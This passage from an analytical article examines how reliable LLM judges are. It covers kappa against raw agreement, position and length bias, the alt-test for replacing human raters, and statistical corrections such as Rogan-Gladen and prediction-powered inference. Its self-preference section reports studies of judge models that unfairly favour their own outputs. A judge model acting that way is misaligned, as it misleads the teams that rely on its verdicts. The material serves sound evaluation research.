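| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |

The headline finding is the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which ranges from 33.8 to 41.3 points. Norman and colleagues attribute it to agreement by chance, but their own figures contradict this. If Gemini's two figures describe the same verdicts and c is the chance agreement, then

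0.511 = (0.849 − c) / (1 − c), which gives c ≈ 0.69.

Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement at about 0.33. Raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, less than eight points lower.

Ties probably explain the rest of the gap, since raw agreement leaves them out and kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini matched the human label on about 67.4% of all comparisons. The gap then has two parts:

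| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement without ties | 84.9% | |
| Raw agreement with ties (inferred) | 67.4% | 17.5 |
| Kappa | 0.511 | 16.3 |

Correcting for chance therefore explains just under half of the gap. Norman and colleagues don't publish the middle figure, but it is close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 when ties counted. As another check, Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement on JudgeBench, which has no tied labels, is 81.7% and its kappa is 0.633. Together these imply chance agreement of 50%, as expected for two balanced labels.

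Gemini's JudgeBench figures are less consistent with each other. Its kappa of 0.841 would correspond to raw agreement of about 92%, but the published figure is 96.4%. The raw figure may leave out items on which Gemini gave no clear verdict.

The warning about quoting 85% agreement still holds, but a kappa of 0.511 doesn't make Gemini a poor judge of preferences. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.45 for the original human voters, who agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties counted. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478 between MT-Bench's human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a separate test on 400 MT-Bench items, reports a best kappa of 0.549.

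### Why the rankings change

Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Norman and colleagues give the largest change in rank as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in the text, and the published kappas support 15. In the text, they also place Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, but Opus is fourth on RewardBench.

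Rank changes can make small differences look large. On MT-Bench, all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average. Llama, in 5th place, is only 0.03 ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, in 15th. Even if the 2,391 comparisons were independent, each kappa would have a standard error of about 0.014, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

On JudgeBench, where kappa ranges from 0.271 to 0.875, Haiku leads Llama by 37 points. A team that needs a judge to check refund calculations would make a serious mistake by choosing Llama for its MT-Bench rank.

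### Consistent judges with position bias

Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated themselves almost perfectly but had strong position bias:

| | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
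| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

A judge can be consistent and still biased. One that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability and the worst possible position bias.

However, the reported position-bias figures may be twice as high as the formula allows. When swapping the answers changes the verdict, the same position wins both times. If there are no ties and every flip favours the same position, a flip rate of 18.9% raises that position's share of wins from 50% to 59.5%. That is a bias of 0.095, half the figure reported for Qwen. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same mismatch. Norman and colleagues may have reported the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, or counted ties in a way they don't describe. If the figures are doubled, neither judge's corrected bias exceeds the researchers'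 0.10 threshold for severe bias, but Qwen still changes its verdict on nearly one pair in five when the answers are swapped.

MiniMax M2.7 flips almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias is only 0.020, presumably because its flips go in both directions and cancel out. A team that measured only position bias would miss them.

Answer order affects verdicts more when the questions are hard. The average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, perhaps because a judge that can't identify the correct answer is more easily affected by position. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

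High test-retest reliability also results partly from setting the temperature to 0. When Haldar and Hockenmaier allowed three open models' output to vary, reliability on MT-Bench was only 0.265 to 0.563. The most consistent of the three, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items.

Removing the variation doesn't make a judge more accurate. On SummaC, a test of whether summaries match their source articles, the majority verdict of three varied runs was 1.4 to 3 points more accurate than a single run without variation.

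Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same difference between consistency and accuracy in two older models that people can run on their own computers. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times over, and nine people scored the same answers:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
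| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

LLaMA was more consistent but less accurate. Its scores correlated poorly with human scores, and being too generous doesn't explain this, because raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation. On maths questions, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.026.

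The nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them can't explain the result either. But GPT-2, a tiny and outdated model, wrote all the answers, and both judges are small, so the results are only weak evidence of how a current judge would score a good chatbot.

### Length bias

In 2023, judge models often favored longer answers, even when the extra length added no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

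Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias is now small, at least with their prompt.

Correlation with length is a weak test of bias, though, because a longer answer may win by covering more of the question. A more direct test is to add useless text to an answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this on LLMBar, the test set whose wrong answers have superficial appeal. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. One of those models, M2.7, had the lowest length correlation in the audit, at 0.0004, so a team shouldn't rely on the correlation alone.

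### What happens when the judge changes

Developers replace judges when a better model comes out or a provider retires an old one. Suppose the shop's old judge passes 90% of the support bot's replies. The team then changes the judge while also improving the bot, and the pass rate falls to 86%. If the new judge would have passed only 84% of the *old* replies, the bot improved even though its score fell. To find this out, the team has to run the new judge on stored replies that the old judge scored. The team can then compare both judges' scores with human labels on some of those replies to see which judge is more accurate.

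A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Of the 18 upgrades they tested from one model to the next, only two produced statistically significant improvements after they corrected for the number of tests. Both were from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%.

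On PandaLM, a set of human preferences between answers, even increasing model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters didn't improve accuracy, which was 77.9% for the smallest model and 76.9% for the largest. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise datasets. Some small improvements may be real, since one of the four datasets had only 200 items.

More accurate judges tended to be less sensitive to order. The flip rate on LLMBar was 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models.

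Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict added little. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 judges usually repeated their mistakes, and the correlation between their errors was at least 0.94. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

Having two judges debate produced much larger changes. Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts became 31.7 points more accurate after up to three rounds of debate with GLM-5.1, a much stronger model. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, so some of the gain may come from correcting those false votes. Nobody can check how much, because Yang and colleagues didn't save the replies.

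### Self-preference

Norman and colleagues didn't test for self-preference, although developers often use a judge to compare its own answers with a competitor's. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that self-preference in judging news summaries correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own text.

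A judge that chooses its own answer may simply be right, so later studies looked at cases where its answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this isn't enough. A model tends to give worse answers to questions it finds hard, and on those questions it may misjudge anyone's answer. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured

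excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's inferior answer).

On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answers over better ones 37.6% of the time. It chose other models' inferior answers over the same better ones 32.7% of the time, a difference of only 4.9 points.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. Subtracting the control left only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured. When they repeated Panickssery and colleagues' work on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49% of the time and other models' 67% of the time, the opposite of self-preference. This result comes from 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior.

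Self-preference also varied widely around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points, and larger models generally showed more self-preference than smaller ones.

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to hide the models' names from judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so that writing style couldn't reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

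In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own written medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The two results are compatible if judges favour their own writing style even when the names are hidden.

Familiarity with the wording doesn't seem to fully explain why judges favor their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs that the judges found similarly predictable. Judges still gave their own outputs 1.48 times as much undeserved credit as the others on programming problems, but only 1.03 times as much on HealthBench. A team can avoid the problem by using a judge unrelated to any of the models being compared.

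People can also write text specifically to mislead an evaluator.

### A minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before a team puts a judge to use:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat each evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies.
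4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps are inexpensive and would reveal the problems with a judge like Qwen 3 8B. But they don't compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on the product team's own outputs, which is the comparison the team needs most. A judge can pass all five steps without being tested on material specific to the product, such as a refund policy.

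The protocol also lacks a human baseline, so it's hard to tell whether a kappa is good. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues' best judge reached 0.753, below the human level of 0.920. On a set of technical support answers, a lower kappa of 0.620 exceeded the human level of 0.562. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) includes this comparison in its test. Three people labelled each of 1,994 items, with an average kappa of 0.801 between them, and 27 of the 54 judges tested came close to that level or exceeded it.

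Kappa is a poor main result when nearly all replies are good. Suppose a person and a judge each fail a different one of 100 replies. They agree on 98 replies, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and uses other measures, including PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1. PABAK would be 0.96 here, even though the judge missed the only bad reply. It would be more useful to collect extra bad replies and report how many the judge catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails.

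None of the five steps shows which items a judge gets wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that 17 small open models and eight people gave to 1,600 news summaries. They first estimated the quality of each summary and the strictness of each rater, then called a summary hard if its ratings still differed a lot from what those estimates predicted. The models' and people's estimates of quality correlated moderately (0.37), but the correlation for difficulty was only 0.15.

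The judge models had particular trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of items were hard for them and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% of items were hard for the models and 57% were hard for people. A team that uses human reviewers only for items that people find difficult could therefore rely on the judge alone to catch factual errors that a person would easily have spotted.

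## A statistical test for replacing human raters

A team that follows the audit's protocol gets a kappa but still has to decide whether it is high enough to stop hiring raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. The *alternative annotator test*, or alt-test, determines whether a model represents a group of human raters at least as well as one of the group's own members would, after an allowance for the model's lower cost. It therefore compares the model with another person the team could hire, who would also make mistakes.

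### How the test works

The test needs m human raters (m ≥ 3) to label the same sample of n items. The symbol h_j denotes rater j, and f denotes the model.

1. Leave out rater j. For each item, compute the model's alignment score S(f), the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the model. Compute S(h_j) for the left-out rater in the same way.
2. Set W_f = 1 if S(f) is at least as high as S(h_j), and 0 otherwise. Set W_h = 1 if S(h_j) is at least as high as S(f), and 0 otherwise. In a tie, both are 1.
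3. Average each over the n items. The results, ρ_f and ρ_h, estimate how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is the allowance for the model's lower cost. For each item, let d = W_h − W_f. With d̄ for the mean of d and s for its standard deviation, the test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). A strongly negative t gives a small p-value, which counts as a win for the model.
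5. Repeat this for every rater, then correct for having run m tests. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one in place i with (i/m) · q / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), where q is usually 0.05. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold. The model wins against that rater and all those with smaller p-values.
6. The winning rate ω is the share of raters the model wins against. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

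For numerical ratings, S is the negative of the typical distance from the other raters' scores, so a higher S means closer agreement. For free text, S is a similarity measure.

Calderon and colleagues require at least 30 items per rater for the t-test and find that 50 to 100 are usually enough. As a rule of thumb, they set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A larger ε lets the model fall further short of the human rater, and they allow more for experts, such as doctors, because their time costs more. This is reasonable for managing a research budget, but it would be a strange way to set a safety standard. They do say that the choice should also reflect how serious mistakes would be.

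### An example with three raters

Suppose three trained employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and an evaluator model each mark the same 100 support bot replies pass or fail. All four agree on 63 replies. On 12, the three people agree and the evaluator gives the opposite mark. On the other 25, one person disagrees with the other two, and the evaluator's mark matches the majority. That person is Ana 14 times, Ben 10 times and Chloe once.

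When Ana is the one left out, she beats the evaluator on the 12 replies where it stands alone, and it beats her on the 14 where she does. Every other reply is a tie, because she and the evaluator gave the same verdict. With ε at 0.15, the results are:

| Rater left out | ρ_f | ρ_h | d̄ | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.02 | −3.32 | 0.0006 |
| Ben | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −2.76 | 0.003 |
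| Chloe | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 | −1.16 | 0.12 |

The thresholds for the three p-values are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The evaluator wins against Ana and Ben but not Chloe, so ω is 2/3 and the evaluator passes.

The evaluator can win without being better than the human rater. Ben matched his colleagues slightly more often than the evaluator did, and it won only because of the allowance. It also passed the test despite contradicting a unanimous panel on 12% of the replies.

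With ε at 0.10, the p-values become 0.011, 0.046 and 0.61. Ana's and Ben's are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator would still pass without the correction. With it, none of the p-values is low enough, so ω falls to zero.

Counting each rater equally makes little sense if only Chloe really knows the refund policy. Calderon and colleagues let a team weight raters by quality. If Chloe counts three times as much as each of the others, ω at the original ε is 2/5 and the evaluator fails.

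### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and small models from Meta and Mistral. The last two couldn't process images, so they sat out two tasks. These are the results with plain instructions and no examples:

| Task | Raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
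| Sentiment about food, service, noise and ambience | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 students | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Relations between words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
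| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Judging chatbot answers, summaries and replies to teenagers comes closest to an evaluator's usual job. The models passed only 2 of 18 tests on those three tasks, compared with 23 of 38 on the other seven. The first three are also the ones with expert raters, so the table doesn't show whether the models did worse because the tasks were harder or because the human raters were better.

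Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while pairs of human raters agreed 66% of the time. Most items there had only two raters, so excluding one left only one person's opinion for comparison.

Results also differed between criteria within the same task. For skin lesions, all four models passed the test on colour and on the presence of a bluish glow, but failed it on asymmetry and irregular borders. For replies to teenagers, five of six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on whether the reply suited the teenager's mental state. A team therefore has to test each criterion separately.

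Calderon and colleagues tried three other prompting methods on five of the datasets: giving four labelled examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining the verdicts of several models and prompts. They drew 100 random samples, each with three raters and 100 items. Examples helped most on summaries, where they raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77, probably by showing it how generously the experts scored. But on the replies to teenagers, they lowered GPT-4o's rate from 0.55 to 0.03. Asking for reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases, and no method reached 0.5 on MT-Bench.

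The choice of ε could largely determine whether a model passes the test. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, all four failed on nine of the ten datasets when it was below 0.05. When it was above 0.3, nearly every model passed on every dataset except SummEval. Teams should fix ε before seeing the results, because otherwise they can often choose a value that gives the answer they want.

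### How a bad evaluator can pass

A judge can pass the test by giving the most common verdict every time. On SummEval, experts gave the top score for factual consistency to 89% of summaries. The Mistral model gave it to 97% and won against all three experts, although its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10.

The same thing can happen with the support bot. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are bad, and three perfect raters fail those five. An evaluator that passes every reply ties with each rater on 95 replies and loses on five, so d̄ is 0.05. With ε at 0.15, t is about −4.6, and the evaluator wins against all three raters even though it catches none of the bad replies. It would also pass the test with ε at 0.10.

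Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. The five bad replies together then count as much as the 95 good ones, ρ_f drops to 0.5, and the evaluator fails. But the weighted result depends heavily on those five replies, so a team should also collect more bad ones.

Poor raters also make the test easier to pass. In simulations, Calderon and colleagues replaced a share of each rater's correct labels with random ones. A model that was much less noisy than the raters could pass even with ε at zero. Passing is the right result if the team's only alternative is to hire more raters like them, but it isn't evidence that the labels are good. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the raters' qualifications and how much they agree with each other, and to keep ε at 0.1 or below when agreement is low.

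The test can't detect an error that all the raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes/no and other categorical verdicts, a judge that always gives the raters' majority verdict gets a perfect ρ_f. Suppose the shop has just cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, and none of the three raters knows. An evaluator that applies the new rule loses to all of them on every affected reply, while one that applies the old rule does well.

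A pass also applies only to the model, prompt and kind of data tested, so a vendor upgrade like the one at MagicSchool can make it out of date overnight. Correcting the errors in a score computed from the evaluator's labels is a separate statistical problem, which passing the test does not solve.

### Uses and a revised test in 2026

Researchers have begun to cite the test to justify using a model judge, sometimes with very small samples. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used three graduate students and two sets of just over 70 questions, which is within the recommended range. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) used 29 items for one of its tasks, labelling patterns in a language model's internal activity. The model matched all three people on every item, and the paper calls it "statistically indistinguishable" from them. But a model that disagreed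 with people on nearly 10% of such items would still match them on all 29 about one time in 20.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to marking students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 marking criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. The study tried 5,787 combinations, about 56 per criterion, and 2,423 passed. The test corrects for the number of raters but not for choosing the best of 56 combinations, so a team that chooses this way should test its choice again on new answers.

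Many datasets don't suit the test because each rater labels only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, too few to test a judge meaningfully against any one rater. The paper instead reports the average of ρ_f over all raters, which can be used to compare judges but not to decide whether one can replace human raters.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, address this with a new version of the test. Their team includes all three inventors of the original. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and picks three human labels for each. It measures the agreement among those labels with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the model's and measures again. With R_h for the agreement of the all-human panel and R_m for that of the mixed one, the model passes if

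R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

in at least 95% of the samples. If people's agreement is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04. It shrinks as human agreement rises, so the team no longer has to choose ε according to the type of rater, though the 0.1 is still a choice.

Omar and colleagues set that value using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Results were similar on a set of labelled photographs with known answers, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, recognising objects in photographs is much more clear-cut than judging a chatbot.

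They also tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Counting each model's best prompting method raised this to 95, though selecting the best results again inflates the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method. But no model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and replacing one person with the best model cut it to 0.61.

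Low agreement among human raters can also make a pass on this test meaningless. A simulated model that gave random labels began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is below 0.2 in several of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices.

### Whose judgment counts when raters disagree

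Both versions of the test measure a model against what the raters have in common. That suits a team that needs one verdict per reply, but it can hide disagreement between groups of people. Omar and colleagues studied chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, with raters in 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against all raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed against every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

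A team with at least three raters per item from each group can require the evaluator to pass the test in every group. It can also give more weight to minority views. Calderon and colleagues suggest this for hate speech, because a lone objector may be the only rater who understood the post.

If a single expert's judgment should count above everyone else's, the alt-test can use that expert's labels as the standard and compare the model with cheaper non-experts. The result shows whether the model's labels match the expert's more closely than the non-experts' labels do, which is easy to achieve if the non-experts are poor at the job.

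*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test with a different goal. The test replaces each rater in turn with the model and requires agreement to stay about the same, so a model that makes the panel more consistent can fail. This makes sense when researchers want to preserve the variety of people's opinions, but not when an evaluator applies a refund policy, where greater consistency is no reason to reject it. The model they tested passed on film ratings but not on judgments of political claims.

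### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes a rater would accept two different verdicts on the same item but has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing this choice can lead a team to pick the wrong evaluator.

Suppose three people rate 100 support bot replies as polite or rude. Twenty replies are curt, and all three people think either label is defensible, but when they have to choose, they choose "rude". Evaluator A also accepts both labels for those 20 but gives "polite" when it has to choose, and it matches the people on the other 80. Evaluator B accepts only "rude" for the curt replies and gets five of the others wrong. The shop wants to block a reply only if "polite" would be indefensible:

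| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the people's | 80 | 95 |
| Correct decisions about blocking | 100 | 75 |

The alt-test would be wrong in the same way as raw agreement. With ε at 0.15, evaluator A fails with a d̄ of 0.20, while evaluator B passes with a d̄ of 0.05.

Guerdan and colleagues studied 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. The models rated each item in two ways, by choosing one option and by listing every option they judged reasonable. For each measure of agreement, the researchers selected the judge that scored best, then tested how well it decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. Judges selected on single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected on lists of reasonable options.

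The 31% is the worst case, and it rests partly on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's single choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model which other options those people would have accepted. They varied how often someone who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one, within the range they had measured in the judges. When they assumed this was rare, the best single-choice measures did almost as well as the lists. They didn't ask the original raters, so their results don't show how large the problem is in practice.

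The easiest remedy is to tell raters how to handle borderline cases, such as by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable, which takes more effort per item. A team that already has single-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete lists of reasonable ratings.

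## Correcting an evaluator's scores with a small human sample

An evaluator that fails the replacement test can still help a team measure its system, as long as people label a random sample of the same outputs. The team uses those labels to estimate how far off the evaluator's average score is, then adjusts the average. The individual verdicts don't change, so the team can use this method to estimate what share of a support bot's replies are acceptable, but not to decide whether to send a particular reply.

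Suppose the evaluator has scored 10,000 of the bot's replies and passed 80% of them. Employees label 200 replies, picked at random, and pass 74%. The evaluator passes 82% of the same 200 and agrees with the employees on 85%. Only one table fits these figures:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: pass | 141 | 23 | 164 |
| Evaluator: fail | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

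The evaluator is too lenient, so the true pass rate is probably below 80%. With 10,000 replies, the usual margin of error on that 80% is less than one point, but it does not account for the evaluator's mistakes.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. It needs two error rates. The *sensitivity* q₁ is here the share of good replies that the evaluator passes, and the *specificity* q₀ is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the evaluator's pass rate is

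p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀).

The first term is the good replies it rightly passes and the second is the bad ones it wrongly passes. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the sample, q₁ is 141/148, or 95.3%, and q₀ is 29/52, or 55.8%. The corrected pass rate is therefore 0.358/0.510, or about 70.1%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often, so its scores contain no information about θ. Here J is 0.51, so if the bot's true pass rate rose by ten points, the pass rate measured by the evaluator would rise by only about five.

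When failures are rare, small mistakes in the error rates can greatly change the formula's result. In the earlier chatbot example, the formula converts the 5.85% of replies flagged into the true failure rate of 1%, but a team that believed the false-alarm rate was 5.5% instead of 5% would get 0.4%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study of the test, one of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. Because of that one false positive, the correction lowers the estimated infection rate by more than half, to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

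Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges. For N scored outputs, with m₀ bad and m₁ good ones in the human sample, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

For the support bot, this gives a standard error of 4.8 points. If the team ignored the evaluator and reported the employees' 74%, the standard error would be 3.1 points, so using the evaluator makes the estimate less precise. This happens because the specificity is estimated from only 52 bad replies and dividing by J² nearly quadruples the variance.

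Lee and colleagues find that the correction does better than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

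### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips the error rates and estimates the evaluator's average mistake directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, and they trace the version for averages to older methods in survey sampling. Let f be the evaluator's verdict and Y the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

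θ = (average of f over all N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled outputs).

For the support bot, that is 80% + (74% − 82%) = 72%.

A biased evaluator doesn't bias the result, though a poor one makes it less precise. The evaluator's mean score on a random sample equals, in expectation, its mean over all the outputs, so the two cancel and leave the human pass rate. The method assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the ones the team wants to measure, that nobody used those labels to build the evaluator, and that the human labels are correct.

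The variance has one part for each average:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The first part is 0.16/10,000, or 0.000016. For the second, Y − f is −1 on the 23 replies that the evaluator wrongly passed, +1 on the 7 it wrongly failed, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.15 − 0.08² = 0.1436, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00072. The standard error of the total is 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the human labels alone. A team without an evaluator would need about 262 labels to get the same precision, so the evaluator saves about 62 labels.

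That is a modest return on 10,000 evaluations, and a worse evaluator would give a negative one. If it agreed with people on only 75% of replies, with the same pass rates, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the evaluator a weight λ:

θ = (human pass rate on the sample) + λ · (evaluator's pass rate overall − its pass rate on the sample).

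With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the evaluator. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f)),

which is about 0.65 here. The estimate becomes 74% − 0.65 × 2 points, or 72.7%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that such an estimate is worth:

n / (1 − ρ² · (1 − n/N)),

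where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and people's. In the example ρ² is 0.34, so the 200 labels are worth about 300.

The Rogan–Gladen correction turns out to have the same form. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it corresponds to a weight of 1/J, so all the estimates fit in one table:

| | Weight on the evaluator | Pass rate | Standard error |
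|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 74.0% | 3.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.65 | 72.7% | 2.5 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 72.0% | 2.7 points |
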